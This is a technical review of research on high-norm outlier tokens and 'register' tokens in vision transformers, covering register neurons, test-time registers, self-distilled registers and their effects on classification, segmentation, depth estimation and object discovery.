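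## The neurons that create outlier tokens, and registers added at test time

Masking an outlier token doesn't change the part of the network that created it, so another token can become an outlier instead. Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause in the MLPs and found a few neurons that increase a token's norm. By editing these neurons' activations, they could control where outliers appear or prevent them altogether.

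### A few neurons in the middle of the network

Jiang and colleagues recorded the largest patch norm in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 after every attention step and every MLP for 1,000 ImageNet images. They traced the outliers to the MLP of layer 6 (counting from 0). In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the norm jumped after the MLP of layer 17.

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, w_n + b$$

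Here a_n(x) is the activation of neuron n for token x, w_n is the neuron's vector of output weights, and b is a constant. A neuron adds the same vector w_n for every token, scaled by its activation, so if the same few neurons create every outlier, the outliers will all point in much the same direction.

To find these neurons, Jiang and colleagues calculated the average activation of every neuron in the layer, once for the patch with the highest norm and once for a random ordinary patch. In OpenCLIP, most neurons were close to zero on the outlier, while fewer than 10 had very high activations. In DINOv2, fewer than 25 had very high activations. When plotted over the image, the activations of individual neurons in this group matched the patch norms almost perfectly, so they were high on all the outliers and not just the largest. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons.

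The output weights of these neurons connect them to the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described. In layer 5 of OpenCLIP, register neurons have unusually large weights in a few coordinates, such as 579 and 408, while randomly chosen neurons do not. Suppose ten neurons each have an activation of 10 and a weight of 1 in coordinate 579. Together they add 100 to that coordinate, which the residual stream carries through the later layers.

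### How the search works

The search for register neurons needs no training, only a small set of images.

1. In each image, mark the patch tokens whose norm exceeds a threshold.
2. For every neuron up to a chosen layer, average its activation over the marked tokens.
3. Average the results over all images.
4. Keep the k neurons with the highest averages.

For neuron n in layer ℓ, with M images and a set O_i of marked tokens in image i, the score is

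$$\bar a_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(I_i, p)$$

| Setting | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where outliers appear | 6 | 17 |
| Last layer searched | 5 | 17 |
| Norm threshold | 75 | 150 |
| Neurons kept | 10 | 45 |
| MLP neurons in the model | about 37,000 | about 98,000 |

In OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues searched for register neurons only up to layer 5, one layer before the outliers appear. Changing these neurons still changed the activations in layer 6 accordingly. The computation that produces an outlier evidently spans several layers, even though the norm jumps in one.

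The score would also be high for a neuron that fires strongly on every patch, because the search never compares outliers with ordinary patches. It also ignores the output weights, so it could miss a neuron with a moderate activation and a very large w_n. A stricter criterion would multiply the difference in activation between outliers and ordinary patches by the length of w_n.

Researchers choose how many neurons to keep. Jiang and colleagues kept 100 for the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder inside LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about images. *YARD* (2026) uses the same idea to reduce invented content in such models' answers. It kept 10 in the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-v1.5, after averaging over 128 images.

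Hong and colleagues object that the layers and cutoffs have to be picked by hand for each architecture. They choose layers by comparing how a weight matrix W responds to its real input z and to a random vector z̃ of the same length:

$$\text{NFN}(W; x) = \frac{\|W z(x)\|}{\|W \tilde z(x)\|}$$

A value near 1 means the matrix amplifies the real input no more than it amplifies noise. A high value means the input lies along directions that the matrix amplifies strongly. Hong and colleagues found that the layers with high values are also those where attention sinks become prominent. By default, they take the five layers with the highest values, set the norm threshold from the median and spread of the norms, and rank neurons by their absolute activations in the two preceding layers. They still have to choose how many neurons to keep, typically 32 or 64. Their RegToken gave better images than a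 plain test-time register, but the two differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show that this search finds better neurons.

### Moving an outlier to another patch

High activations on outliers could be a consequence of the high norm and not its cause. To test this, Jiang and colleagues edited the register neurons during the forward pass. If r is the token they want to turn into an outlier, the new activation of each register neuron is

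$$a'_n(t) = \begin{cases} \max_s a_n(s) & \text{if } t = r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The edit gives the chosen token the neuron's highest activation on any token and sets the neuron's activation on all other tokens to zero. If two neurons have their highest values on different patches, the edit moves both values to the chosen token.

When the target was a random patch, that patch had a high norm at the last layer and received high attention from [CLS], while all other patches had low norms and received little attention. The edit also works with several targets at once, and Jiang and colleagues used it to arrange outliers in arbitrary patterns, including a heart.

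They ran two controls on OpenCLIP with randomly chosen neurons, matching the number of register neurons in each layer. In one, they copied each random neuron's own highest activation to the target patch. In the other, they gave the random neurons the much higher activations of the register neurons. Neither produced an outlier. Strong activation therefore causes outliers only in neurons with particular output weights.

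These experiments show that the neurons cause the high norms, at least in the two models, but not why the neurons normally fire on plain background. Lu and colleagues' experiments on CLIP ViT-L/14 suggest that attention in the layers just before these neurons selects the outlier from a set of candidate tokens. The edit bypasses this selection, and since it works on random patches, a token apparently doesn't need any particular content to become an outlier. Background patches must just be where the neurons' input conditions are usually met.

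### A register for a finished model

If an outlier can sit on any token, it can also sit on one outside the image. Jiang and colleagues append a vector of zeros to the input and run it through the network with the other tokens. At each register neuron, the new token receives the highest activation and the image tokens get zero. No weights change. The patches then have no outliers, and the added token has the high norm and attracts the attention instead. (*YARD* uses a milder edit, which redirects only the strongest activations and leaves those of ordinary patches as they were.)

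Layer normalisation turns a token of zeros into the layer's learned shift, so the token enters the first attention step with a query, key and value that are the same for every image. From then on, it takes in image content through attention, like any other token. In DINOv2, Jiang and colleagues do not intervene in the first 12 of the 24 layers, so the test-time register is just an extra token for the first half of the network.

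To find out what it contains at the end, they trained linear probes on single tokens of DINOv2 ViT-L/14. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent.

| Token | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6 | 99.4 | 93.4 |
| Outlier patch | 84.5 | 99.2 | 92.8 |
| Test-time register | 84.5 | 99.1 | 93.0 |
| Trained register | 83.1 | 99.2 | 93.0 |
| Central patch | 73.3 | 98.0 | 88.1 |

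The test-time register matches the outlier patch, although it never represented any part of the image. The trained register comes from a separately trained DINOv2, so the 1.4-point difference on ImageNet may be unrelated to how the registers were created. The central patch is a strong baseline because it often lies on the object, yet it trails by 11 points. Darcet and colleagues measured only 69.0% for outliers on ImageNet, even though they used the larger ViT-g. The protocols must differ considerably, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

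This is good evidence that the information about the whole image arrives through attention and isn't tied to a background patch. It is still unclear whether the token collects this information because it is an outlier. Jiang and colleagues do not report probing an added token that lacks the register neurons' activations. If such a token also scored about 84%, that would mean it picks up the information just by passing through the layers. A much lower score would suggest that a high norm helps a token gather it.

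To study what kind of information test-time registers hold, Hong and colleagues ran a principal component analysis and then applied a Fourier transform to the coordinates of each token's vector. Test-time registers had a larger share of their energy in low frequencies than [CLS] or the average patch did. These frequencies are along a list of features, not across the image, so the finding alone is not evidence about smooth colours or lighting. But the measure correlated moderately with the share of low frequencies in the image's pixels, which is some evidence that the registers reflect coarse image structure.

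### Starting values and the number of registers

The starting value of the test-time register hardly matters. On ImageNet, the probe reached 84.5% when the token started as zeros or as the average of the patch tokens, and 84.6% when it started as Gaussian noise with their mean and spread. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the large activations, which dominate the token's effect during attention and make its smaller coordinates almost irrelevant.

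This would explain why the attention maps look the same for all three, but not the probe scores. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, the large activations vary little between images, so the class information is probably in the smaller coordinates. A simpler explanation for the probe scores is that what the token accumulates over 24 layers outweighs its starting value.

Adding more registers made little difference either. In the last attention layer of DINOv2 ViT-L/14, Jiang and colleagues measured what the registers contribute to the other tokens:

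$$u_i = \sum_{j \in R} a_{ij} v_j$$

where R is the set of registers. They compared the contribution of one register with that of several, each of which received the activations of a different, randomly assigned group of register neurons. The cosine similarity was 0.998 for two registers and still 0.985 for five.

The cosine compares only directions, so this test can miss a change in how much attention the registers receive. Suppose all registers have the same value v′. Their joint contribution is then v′ times their total share of attention, which points the same way whether that share is 20% or 60%. But a larger share leaves less attention for the patches. A test of the number of registers should therefore report the length of the contribution as well as its direction.

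Jiang and colleagues also tried to compress the four registers of the trained DINOv2 into one by taking, for each coordinate, the value with the largest magnitude among the four. The contribution of this synthetic register had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to the original contribution. They interpreted this as a sign that trained registers mainly hold large activations, though they may have other functions. The similarity leaves roughly 30% of the squared length of the original contribution unexplained. Part of the mismatch may arise because the model never produced such a vector, but the result still leaves more room for other functions than the near-perfect figures for test-time registers do.

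### Removing outliers without giving them a new place

The same neurons allow a cleaner removal experiment than masking. Jiang and colleagues set the activations of the ten register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero on every token without adding a register, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Accuracy stayed at 71.3% when they moved the activations to a test-time register instead.

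This drop is easier to interpret than the effects of masking, for two reasons. First, the edit disables the neurons that would create substitute outliers, so substitutes are less of a problem than when tokens are masked one after another. Second, the edit is gentler than replacing a whole token with zeros, which Parodi and colleagues found overstates how much models depend on register content. Register neurons fire on few tokens, so a value near zero is normal on most patches. However, if outliers are as regular in this model as they seem, its later layers were never trained on images without them. The drop alone therefore can't show whether the model lost information or just a constant that those layers rely on.

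To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues kept the neurons at zero and gave every attention head an extra key and value, fixed at the averages for a test-time register in that head over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no layer had high-norm tokens.

| What the attention heads receive | Outliers in the network | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier patches, as trained | Yes | 71.3 |
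| No replacement | No | 55.6 |
| One fixed key and value per head | No | 71.3 |

Sun and colleagues had used this construction to train small language models, but here it needs no training. The result confirms the attention-bias view's prediction that a suitable constant should work in a finished model. As far as this test shows, the whole loss of 15.7 points came from the missing constant, because a vector that is the same for every image can't restore anything specific to one image. The constant also doesn't have to vary with the number of outliers, which differs from image to image in the original model.

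The test also avoids the uncertainty about the classifier in Sun and colleagues' experiment with averaged registers. In zero-shot classification, the image vector comes from [CLS] alone, and there is no newly trained classifier that could compensate for small changes in it.

Fesser and colleagues found that the trained registers of DINOv2 ViT-g take over both kinds of sink, mostly the kind with values near zero but sometimes the broadcasting kind. An attention bias can reproduce either kind, because each head has its own fixed pair with its own v′.

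The result counts against the storage view but does not refute it. It shows that OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 can recognise ImageNet classes without reading image-specific content from outliers. However, the patches that would have become outliers keep their own content in this experiment, and the model may get from them, or from other patches, what it would otherwise have read from the outliers.

OpenCLIP may also be an especially easy case. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the public model's value layers, like those of Darcet and colleagues' own version, filter out much of the background noise. If outliers send little to other tokens, they should be easy to replace with a constant. DINOv2 would be a harder test, preferably with aircraft variants or bird species, but Jiang and colleagues tried the attention biases only on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

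### Putting outliers on misleading text

Text in an image can easily mislead CLIP. For example, the model may classify a picture of a dog as a pizza if the dog's collar has a label with the word "pizza" on it. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of error, called a typographic attack, to test what happens to a patch's content when they turn the patch into an outlier.

The experiment used about 1,000 photographs from RTA-100, a dataset in which each object is labeled with the name of another class. Text-recognition software located the largest area of text in each photograph, and the register neurons of OpenAI's CLIP then moved the outliers onto the patches there. The attack counts as successful if the image vector is closer to the written class than to the real one.

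| Treatment | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Text pixels replaced with the region's average colour | 7.6 |
| Outliers moved onto the text patches | 7.5 |

Turning the text patches into outliers worked as well as painting over the text. It required changing about 0.02% of the neurons, while painting altered about 10% of the picture. The nearly identical remainders of 7.5% and 7.6% probably have the same cause, such as text that the software missed, though Jiang and colleagues don't break them down.

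They conclude that the information in an outlier patch disappears from the computation rather than moving elsewhere. The writing no longer affects the answer, which strongly supports this claim in practical terms, but the experiment can't show that the information is gone from the token itself. The large coordinates make all the others small after layer normalisation, so the token could still contain traces of the word but pass on almost none of them. In the 2023 probes, outliers had kept some information about their position.

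The storage view and the attention-bias view both predict this result, since an outlier loses its patch's own content under either. The experiment is more informative about timing. Other tokens could attend to the text patches in the layers before the outliers formed, but they hadn't picked up enough of the word's meaning by then to mislead the model. Anyone who claims that tokens spread object information widely within the first layers has to explain why the same doesn't happen with writing.

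If the text covers a tenth of the picture, the edit creates far more outliers than the model usually has, which might harm the rest of the representation. A choice between two labels is too coarse a test to detect such harm. Ordinary classification among all 100 classes, with outliers placed on the text and then on an equally large area elsewhere, would show whether it occurs.

### Outliers that start in the position embeddings

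Jiang and colleagues mainly studied two models, although their project page also shows attention maps for CLIP and EVA-CLIP. They mention that attention layers or position encodings might also contribute to high norms. There is now good evidence that position encodings do so in SigLIP, an image encoder that Google trained on image-text pairs.

*Tango* (2026), a method for reducing the number of image tokens in video models, found that SigLIP's strongest attention sinks, averaged over 100 videos, were always near the corners of the frame. The token with index 28 almost always received the most attention, with an average rank of 1.28. After layer 0, the largest coordinate of a sink was 212.5, compared with 5.9 for a normal token. The sink's value is about 530 times the median of its own coordinates, below the factor of 1,000 that Sun and colleagues require for a massive activation.

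The sinks in OpenCLIP appear halfway through the network and on different patches in each image. *Tango* traces the sinks in SigLIP to the position embedding, which has an extremely large norm at a few positions. The residual stream carries this large norm from layer to layer. The trace comes from a single example, but SigLIP's sinks occur at fixed positions and have high values right after layer 0, and both facts fit this explanation well.

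Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) independently found the same cause in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, which describes a model that controls a simulated household robot using three cameras and a SigLIP image encoder. When they checked which parts of the picture the robot's actions depended on, the same few cells stood out in every camera and every frame. The position embedding of one cell had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22, and most of that norm came from one coordinate. The 12 cells with the most attention received 31.9% of all the attention on the images.

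Larchenko and colleagues added eight trainable registers to the encoder for each camera and continued training from an existing model. The registers did not take over. Early in the run, the outlier cells were unchanged and the registers had barely moved from their starting values. Larchenko and colleagues then moved the sinks by hand:

1. They set the starting values of the registers to the position embeddings of the cells with the most attention.
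2. They replaced the position embedding of each of these cells with the average of its neighbours.
3. They reset the optimiser's running averages for the parameters they had changed.

The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. The attention then followed the objects and the grippers. Larchenko and colleagues did not test the change separately, and they say they have no evidence that it made the robot more successful.

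The failure of the new registers isn't surprising, because a model that already has working sinks gains little from moving them to new tokens. Darcet and colleagues added their registers at the start of training, before any outliers had formed. The robot's registers might have taken over after many more steps, since Larchenko and colleagues intervened early, but adding an empty token isn't enough in the short run. Wyatt and colleagues similarly found that, with pruning, an extra token helped SigLIP2 only if it received the outlier activations.

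Test-time registers and this manual repair both move whatever makes a token an outlier to a token outside the image. In OpenCLIP that is the activation of ten neurons, and in this SigLIP it is a vector added at the input. Editing middle-layer neurons would presumably do little for a cell that already has a norm of 313 before the first layer.

A position embedding is also the same for every image, so sinks that arise from it hardly fit the storage view, which assumes that the model selects places because their content is redundant. They fit the idea of a constant better, although such a token could still collect image content later.

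Position embeddings can't be the whole explanation, even within the SigLIP family. Kim and colleagues' test with blacked-out backgrounds showed that outliers in SigLIP-B/16 also depend on the image. Wyatt and colleagues report that in SigLIP2 B/16, even the 50 patch tokens with the highest norms at block 3 include only about 18% of the five tokens with the highest norms at the end, compared with 11% by chance. Tokens with extreme position embeddings should stand out from the beginning, so SigLIP2's sinks apparently form later, as they do in OpenCLIP and DINOv2. That may be why a test-time register worked in Wyatt and colleagues' experiment.

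## Effects on classification, segmentation, depth and object discovery

Removing outliers from the patch tokens improves most scores only slightly. ImageNet accuracy rises by less than one point, and often not at all. Segmentation results range from a small loss to a gain of one or two points, and depth estimation improves a little more reliably. Object discovery with DINOv2 improves much more, by over 20 points.

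### Retrained, edited and fine-tuned models

Most comparisons are between a model trained with registers and one trained without them. Darcet and colleagues made this comparison for three training recipes: DINOv2 at Large size and DeiT-III at Base size, both trained on ImageNet-22k (a larger set of labelled photographs than the usual ImageNet), and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, trained on Shutterstock images. Part of any gap between such models may be chance, because two training runs end with different weights even if only the random seed differs.

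Jiang and colleagues' test-time register avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. The two networks being compared therefore differ only in where the outliers occur.

*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PH-Reg, a method that fine-tunes a pretrained model to use registers. PH-Reg needs no labels and starts from two copies of the model, a teacher and a student.

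1. The teacher stays frozen. It processes ten versions of each image, one unaltered and nine with random shifts and mirror flips.
2. The method moves the teacher's features back to their original places in the picture and averages them. The artifacts don't move along with the picture, so the average largely removes them.
3. The student has 16 new registers and sees only the unaltered image. It learns to reproduce the teacher's averaged features t with its own features s by minimising 1 − cos(t, s) + MSE(t, s), where MSE is the mean squared error.
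4. Training changes only the registers, the position embeddings, the first linear map and the last block.

The table shows scores without and with each remedy. Scores in the first three score columns come from a small classifier or regressor on frozen features, and those in the last come from LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels. A dash means the study doesn't report that score.

| Study | Model and remedy | ImageNet (%) | ADE20k (mIoU) | NYUd depth (RMSE) | VOC 2007 (CorLoc, %) |
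|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2 Large, trained registers | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| Marouani and colleagues | DINOv2 Large, trained registers | 85.3 → 85.3 | 45.7 → 45.6 | 0.389 → 0.372 | – |
| Marouani and colleagues | DINOv2 Large, attention bias | 85.3 → 85.4 | 45.7 → 46.2 | 0.389 → 0.373 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | Public DINOv2 Large, trained registers | 86.3 → 86.7 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 0.387 → 0.382 | 32.2 → 56.2 |
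| Jiang and colleagues | Public DINOv2 Large, test-time register | 86.3 → 86.3 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 0.387 → 0.378 | 32.2 → 53.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Public DINOv2 Base, self-distilled registers | – | 47.8 → 48.7 | 0.457 → 0.431 | – |
| Siméoni and colleagues | DINOv3 7B early in training, trained registers | 86.4 → 86.6 | 53.2 → 53.0 | – | – |
| Darcet and colleagues | DeiT-III Base, trained registers | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
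| Darcet and colleagues | OpenCLIP Base, trained registers | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Public OpenCLIP Base, test-time register | 77.4 → 77.5 | 40.2 → 40.3 | 0.603 → 0.595 | 30.8 → 30.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Public OpenCLIP Base, self-distilled registers | – | 37.7 → 39.3 | 0.685 → 0.678 | – |

The figures don't include the spread over repeated training runs. Only the change within a row is meaningful, because the studies differ in training data, image size and probe details.

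### Classification

DINOv2's ImageNet gains with trained registers probably don't come from removing artifacts from the patches. The test-time register also removes them, and it left accuracy at 86.3%. Jiang and colleagues point out that Meta trained the public model with registers separately, so its 0.4-point lead may come from a different starting point or course of training.

Baxevanakis and colleagues compared all four public sizes of DINOv2, using the classifiers that Meta supplies with them.

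| DINOv2 size | Without registers (%) | With registers (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
| Large | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| Giant | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

The Small and Base models have no high-norm outliers to remove, yet they gained about as much as the giant model. The four gains aren't independent evidence, because Meta distilled the three smaller models from the giant one. If the giant model with registers turned out slightly better by chance, distillation could have passed that advantage to the smaller ones.

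Trained registers might also help for reasons unrelated to outliers, for example by giving the model more capacity for computation. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts and gave most of the benefit on dense tasks, but ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more. Using 16 registers increases computation by up to 6%.

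In supervised training, registers seem to improve accuracy even less. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Large model trained on ImageNet with the components of DeiT-III reached 85.39% without registers and 85.42% with them.

Wang and colleagues' own design uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on a patch's place in the grid. With this encoding, ordinary registers lowered the Large model's accuracy from 84.61% to 84.37%. Wang and colleagues explain that an unrotated register matches patches in some positions better than in others, which biases attention towards those positions. Giving the registers their own rotations, at a different frequency, raised accuracy to 84.86%. The three setups ranked in the same order for the Small and Base models, with smaller gaps. Increasing the number of registers from 4 to 16 or 64 changed the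 Base model's accuracy by only 0.04 points.

Zero-shot classification hardly changes either. Darcet and colleagues measured 59.9% accuracy without registers and 60.1% with them in their OpenCLIP model. The public OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 stayed at 76.4% with a test-time register. Jiang and colleagues also added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, and the model's average score on eight question-answering benchmarks remained 46.2.

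### Segmentation

The best evidence that outliers harm segmentation comes from the test-time register, which raised DINOv2 Large from 48.2 to 49.1 mIoU on ADE20k without changing the weights. Average accuracy per class rose from 59.3% to 61.5%, slightly above the 60.8% of the model with trained registers.

The results for trained registers are less consistent. Darcet and colleagues reported a gain of 1.3 points on ADE20k. Marouani and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model size and training dataset and found a loss of 0.1. (On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, their model with registers gained 0.7 points.) Wang, Zhang and Salzmann had measured a gain of 0.2 for the public giant model. Because these results vary so much, a one-point difference between two separately trained models is weak evidence of the effect of registers.

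A large gain would be surprising anyway, because registers hardly changed the ordinary patches. Darcet and colleagues tested how much local information these patches contain. A probe located 65.8% of them correctly with registers and 66.3% without, and the pixel reconstruction error was 16.0 with registers and 15.9 without. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from the few places where outliers used to be.

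Outliers make up 2.4% of the patches in DINOv2 ViT-g, so a probe that mislabelled all of them would lose only about 2.4 points of pixel accuracy. The actual loss is probably smaller, because outliers tend to lie in uniform areas such as sky, where neighbouring patches help fill in the right label.

### Depth estimation

Depth error fell in every DINOv2 comparison in the table. It also fell in Marouani and colleagues' models, although the ADE20k gain did not recur there.

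The way the error is calculated may explain part of this. RMSE squares each error before averaging, so a few very wrong patches count heavily. Suppose 2% of the patches are outliers and the error on all the others is 0.366 metres. The overall error of 0.378 that Darcet and colleagues measured without registers would then require an error of only about 0.76 metres on the outliers:

$$\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.366^2 + 0.02 \times 0.76^2} \approx 0.378$$

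An error twice as large as usual on one patch in fifty would therefore account for the whole improvement.

The probes also receive different inputs. Marouani and colleagues' segmentation probe uses the patch tokens after the final layer normalisation, which brings outliers down to roughly the same length as other tokens. Their depth probe combines features from four layers without that normalisation, so the outliers keep their full length, and a linear regressor that fits ordinary patches may make large errors on them.

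Trained registers reduced depth error most in Darcet and colleagues' OpenCLIP model, from 0.702 to 0.661. This reduction is hard to attribute to outliers alone, because by the same calculation the error on 2% of the patches would have to be about 1.8 metres. Jiang and colleagues' test-time register lowered the error of the public OpenCLIP model only from 0.603 to 0.595. The two models have different training data, so this doesn't rule out a real effect in the first one, but chance differences between the training runs are a plausible explanation.

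### What self-distillation adds

PH-Reg improved segmentation in every model Chen and colleagues tested. On ADE20k, OpenCLIP rose from 37.7 to 39.3 mIoU, and DFN-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on more carefully filtered data, rose from 36.8 to 39.2. A test-time register added only 0.1 to an OpenCLIP model of the same size that was also trained on LAION-2B. Most of the gain from PH-Reg may therefore come from something other than removing high-norm tokens.

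One possible source of PH-Reg's gains is its teacher, which averages ten shifted views of each image. Averaging smooths the features and combines more information than a single view provides, so a student could improve by imitating the averages even without registers. DVT, an earlier denoising method that uses a small extra network and no registers, brought DINOv2 Base to 48.9 on ADE20k, versus 48.7 for PH-Reg. Their depth errors were nearly the same (0.433 and 0.431).

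The teacher's attention is a second confound in the CLIP models. Chen and colleagues use a teacher whose last layer favours neighbouring patches, a modification called NACLIP. The student takes its features directly from the last layer's values, as MaskCLIP does. Across eight tests that segment images by comparing patches with text, the mean mIoU is 32.2 for MaskCLIP, 39.4 for NACLIP and 41.9 for PH-Reg. So the teacher already had about seven of the ten points between MaskCLIP and PH-Reg before any averaging. For depth, PH-Reg's RMSE was slightly worse than MaskCLIP's (0.675 against 0.665), although two other measures of depth accuracy improved.

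A student with the same trainable layers but no registers would show how much the registers contribute. Chen and colleagues varied the number of registers from 0 to 16 but measured only how closely the student matched the teacher's averages. On that measure, a single register helped considerably, and using more than four added little.

The PH-Reg paper also found artifacts that a search for high norms would miss. In OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP, the artifact patches generally had lower norms than their surroundings, while in DFN-CLIP and DINOv2 they had higher ones. This seems to contradict Baxevanakis and colleagues, who found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP Base. The two groups may have measured the norm at different points, since Baxevanakis and colleagues took it before the final normalisation and PH-Reg works with a modified last layer. If low-norm artifacts are common, PH-Reg might remove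 some that a test-time register leaves in place, which would be another reason for PH-Reg's larger gain on OpenCLIP.

### Outliers in DINOv3

When Siméoni and colleagues scaled DINOv2's recipe up to DINOv3's size without registers, high-norm patches appeared again, mostly in the background. They compared three remedies after 150,000 iterations, compared with a million in the full training run. One, value gating, adds a learned vector v′ to the output of each attention layer.

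| Remedy | Patch norms | ImageNet (%) | ADE20k (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Outliers in the background | 86.4 | 53.2 |
| Four registers | No outliers | 86.6 | 53.0 |
| Attention bias | Some outliers remain | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| Value gating | Generally higher, no clear outliers | 86.3 | 52.2 |

Siméoni and colleagues adopted registers because they gave the best performance, but registers did best only on ImageNet. On ADE20k, the model with outliers did best. The team kept the number of registers at four without testing others because each run is expensive. The differences are at most one point and come from early in training, when the outliers may not yet have had their full harmful effect.

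The norms are more informative than the scores because Sun and colleagues had tested explicit biases, an extra key and value in each head, only in small language models. The biases prevented massive activations in those models but left some outliers in DINOv3. Marouani and colleagues found them about as effective as registers in DINOv2 Large, so explicit biases can take over from outliers during training in a vision transformer, at least at that size. It is unclear why some outliers persist in the 7B model. The model may need something that a fixed key and value can't provide, or the biases may take longer to replace the outliers.

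Registers also failed to remove another kind of outlier in DINOv3. A few coordinates had extremely large values in every patch of every image, and these values grew with depth and during training. Because all patches share them, they don't produce specks, much like coordinate 927 in the Large masked autoencoder. Penalising them during training lowered performance, but removing them from a finished model made no significant difference.

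These coordinates can still distort comparisons between models. Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the final layer normalisation, which shrinks the coordinates, before using the output features. For features from earlier layers, they suggest batch normalisation, because the final layer's learned scales don't always suit those features. A gain from registers could therefore depend on how an experimenter normalises the features.

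### Why object discovery is so sensitive

LOST takes one vector f per patch, usually a key or a value from a late attention layer, and uses these vectors to search for the object in five steps. It has no trained classifier that could learn to ignore outliers.

1. Compute the dot product of every pair of patch vectors.
2. Connect two patches if their dot product is positive, and count each patch's connections.
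3. Choose the patch with the fewest connections as the seed.
4. Form a set S from the seed and other patches with few connections whose dot product with the seed is positive.
5. Keep all patches whose average dot product with the vectors in S is positive, and draw a box around the connected region that contains the seed.

The third step relies on objects covering less of the picture than the background, so that an object patch resembles fewer other patches. Outliers break this pattern because they resemble each other and little else. Suppose an image has 100 patches, of which 70 show a wall, 27 show a dog and 3 are outliers on the wall. If patches connect only within their own group, a wall patch has 69 connections, a dog patch 26 and an outlier 2. LOST therefore starts from an outlier and draws its box around a small area of the wall, whereas it would start from the dog if there were no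 outliers.

Three bad patches can make a correct LOST box completely wrong, while the same patches would make a segmentation probe mislabel at most 3% of the image. LOST is therefore good for detecting outliers but a poor guide to how much they affect other tasks.

Most of DINOv2's gain in object discovery comes from moving the outliers. The test-time register raised CorLoc on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, closing 90% of the gap to the separately trained model with registers. CorLoc also rose from 36.8% to 57.9% on VOC 2012 and from 25.4% to 41.9% on COCO.

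The absolute scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues tried keys, queries and values from each of the last four layers and reported the best result. Like Darcet and colleagues, they also manually added a constant to the dot products, which changes which patches count as connected. They searched in the same way for every model, so this is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points.

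Even with registers, DINOv2 scores below the original DINO, which reaches 61.9% on VOC 2007. Registers more than doubled DeiT-III's score, but only to 27.1%. Outliers must be only one reason these models locate objects poorly, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that registers remove high norms without raising Point-in-Box scores.

### Why OpenCLIP does not gain

Trained registers lowered OpenCLIP's scores on all three datasets, from 38.8% to 37.1% on VOC 2007, from 44.3% to 42.0% on VOC 2012 and from 31.0% to 27.9% on COCO. Darcet and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the features that LOST receives. They used values for OpenCLIP and DeiT-III and keys for DINOv2. OpenCLIP's value layers seem to filter out the outliers, so LOST received few of them even without registers.

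The public OpenCLIP model has the same filter, and a test-time register, which clears the outliers without retraining, changed its CorLoc by at most 0.2 points. This supports the explanation for the missing gain. It also suggests that the drop of two or three points with trained registers came from differences between the two training runs rather than from clearing the outliers.

A stricter test would be to run LOST on OpenCLIP's keys, where the outliers are clearly visible. If the explanation is correct, registers should improve the results there. Jiang and colleagues included keys in their search but published only the best score for each model, so an improvement with keys would not show up if values scored higher.

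Because of this filter, OpenCLIP's lack of improvement can't be generalised to other models without checking whether their value layers also remove outliers. DeiT-III gained 15 points on VOC 2007 with value features, so its value layers evidently do not remove them.

### How far the 2023 claims extend

Darcet and colleagues did most of their analysis on DINOv2 ViT-g. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated it on that model and then on others, including Swin and PVT.

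| Claim from 2023 | DINOv2 ViT-g | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts in attention maps are high-norm tokens | Reproduced | Fails in DINOv2 Large |
| High-norm tokens arise in large models | Reproduced | Also arise in small ones, such as DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base |
| They lie where neighbouring patches look alike | Reproduced | Holds in DeiT-III Medium and OpenCLIP Base, weakly in Swin, not in PVT |
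| They contain less local and more global information | Reproduced | Mostly holds in DeiT-III Medium and OpenCLIP Base, mixed in Swin, not in PVT |
| Registers clear the attention maps without harming accuracy | Reproduced | Accuracy also holds in the three smaller DINOv2 models; not tested outside DINOv2 |

The Swin results qualify the fourth claim. Swin's high-norm tokens were better than normal ones for classifying the image (76.2% against 74.1%), as in DINOv2, but they were also slightly better for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. They were worse only for predicting their exact position (13.4% against 19.4%). Evidently, high-norm tokens don't lose their local content in every architecture.

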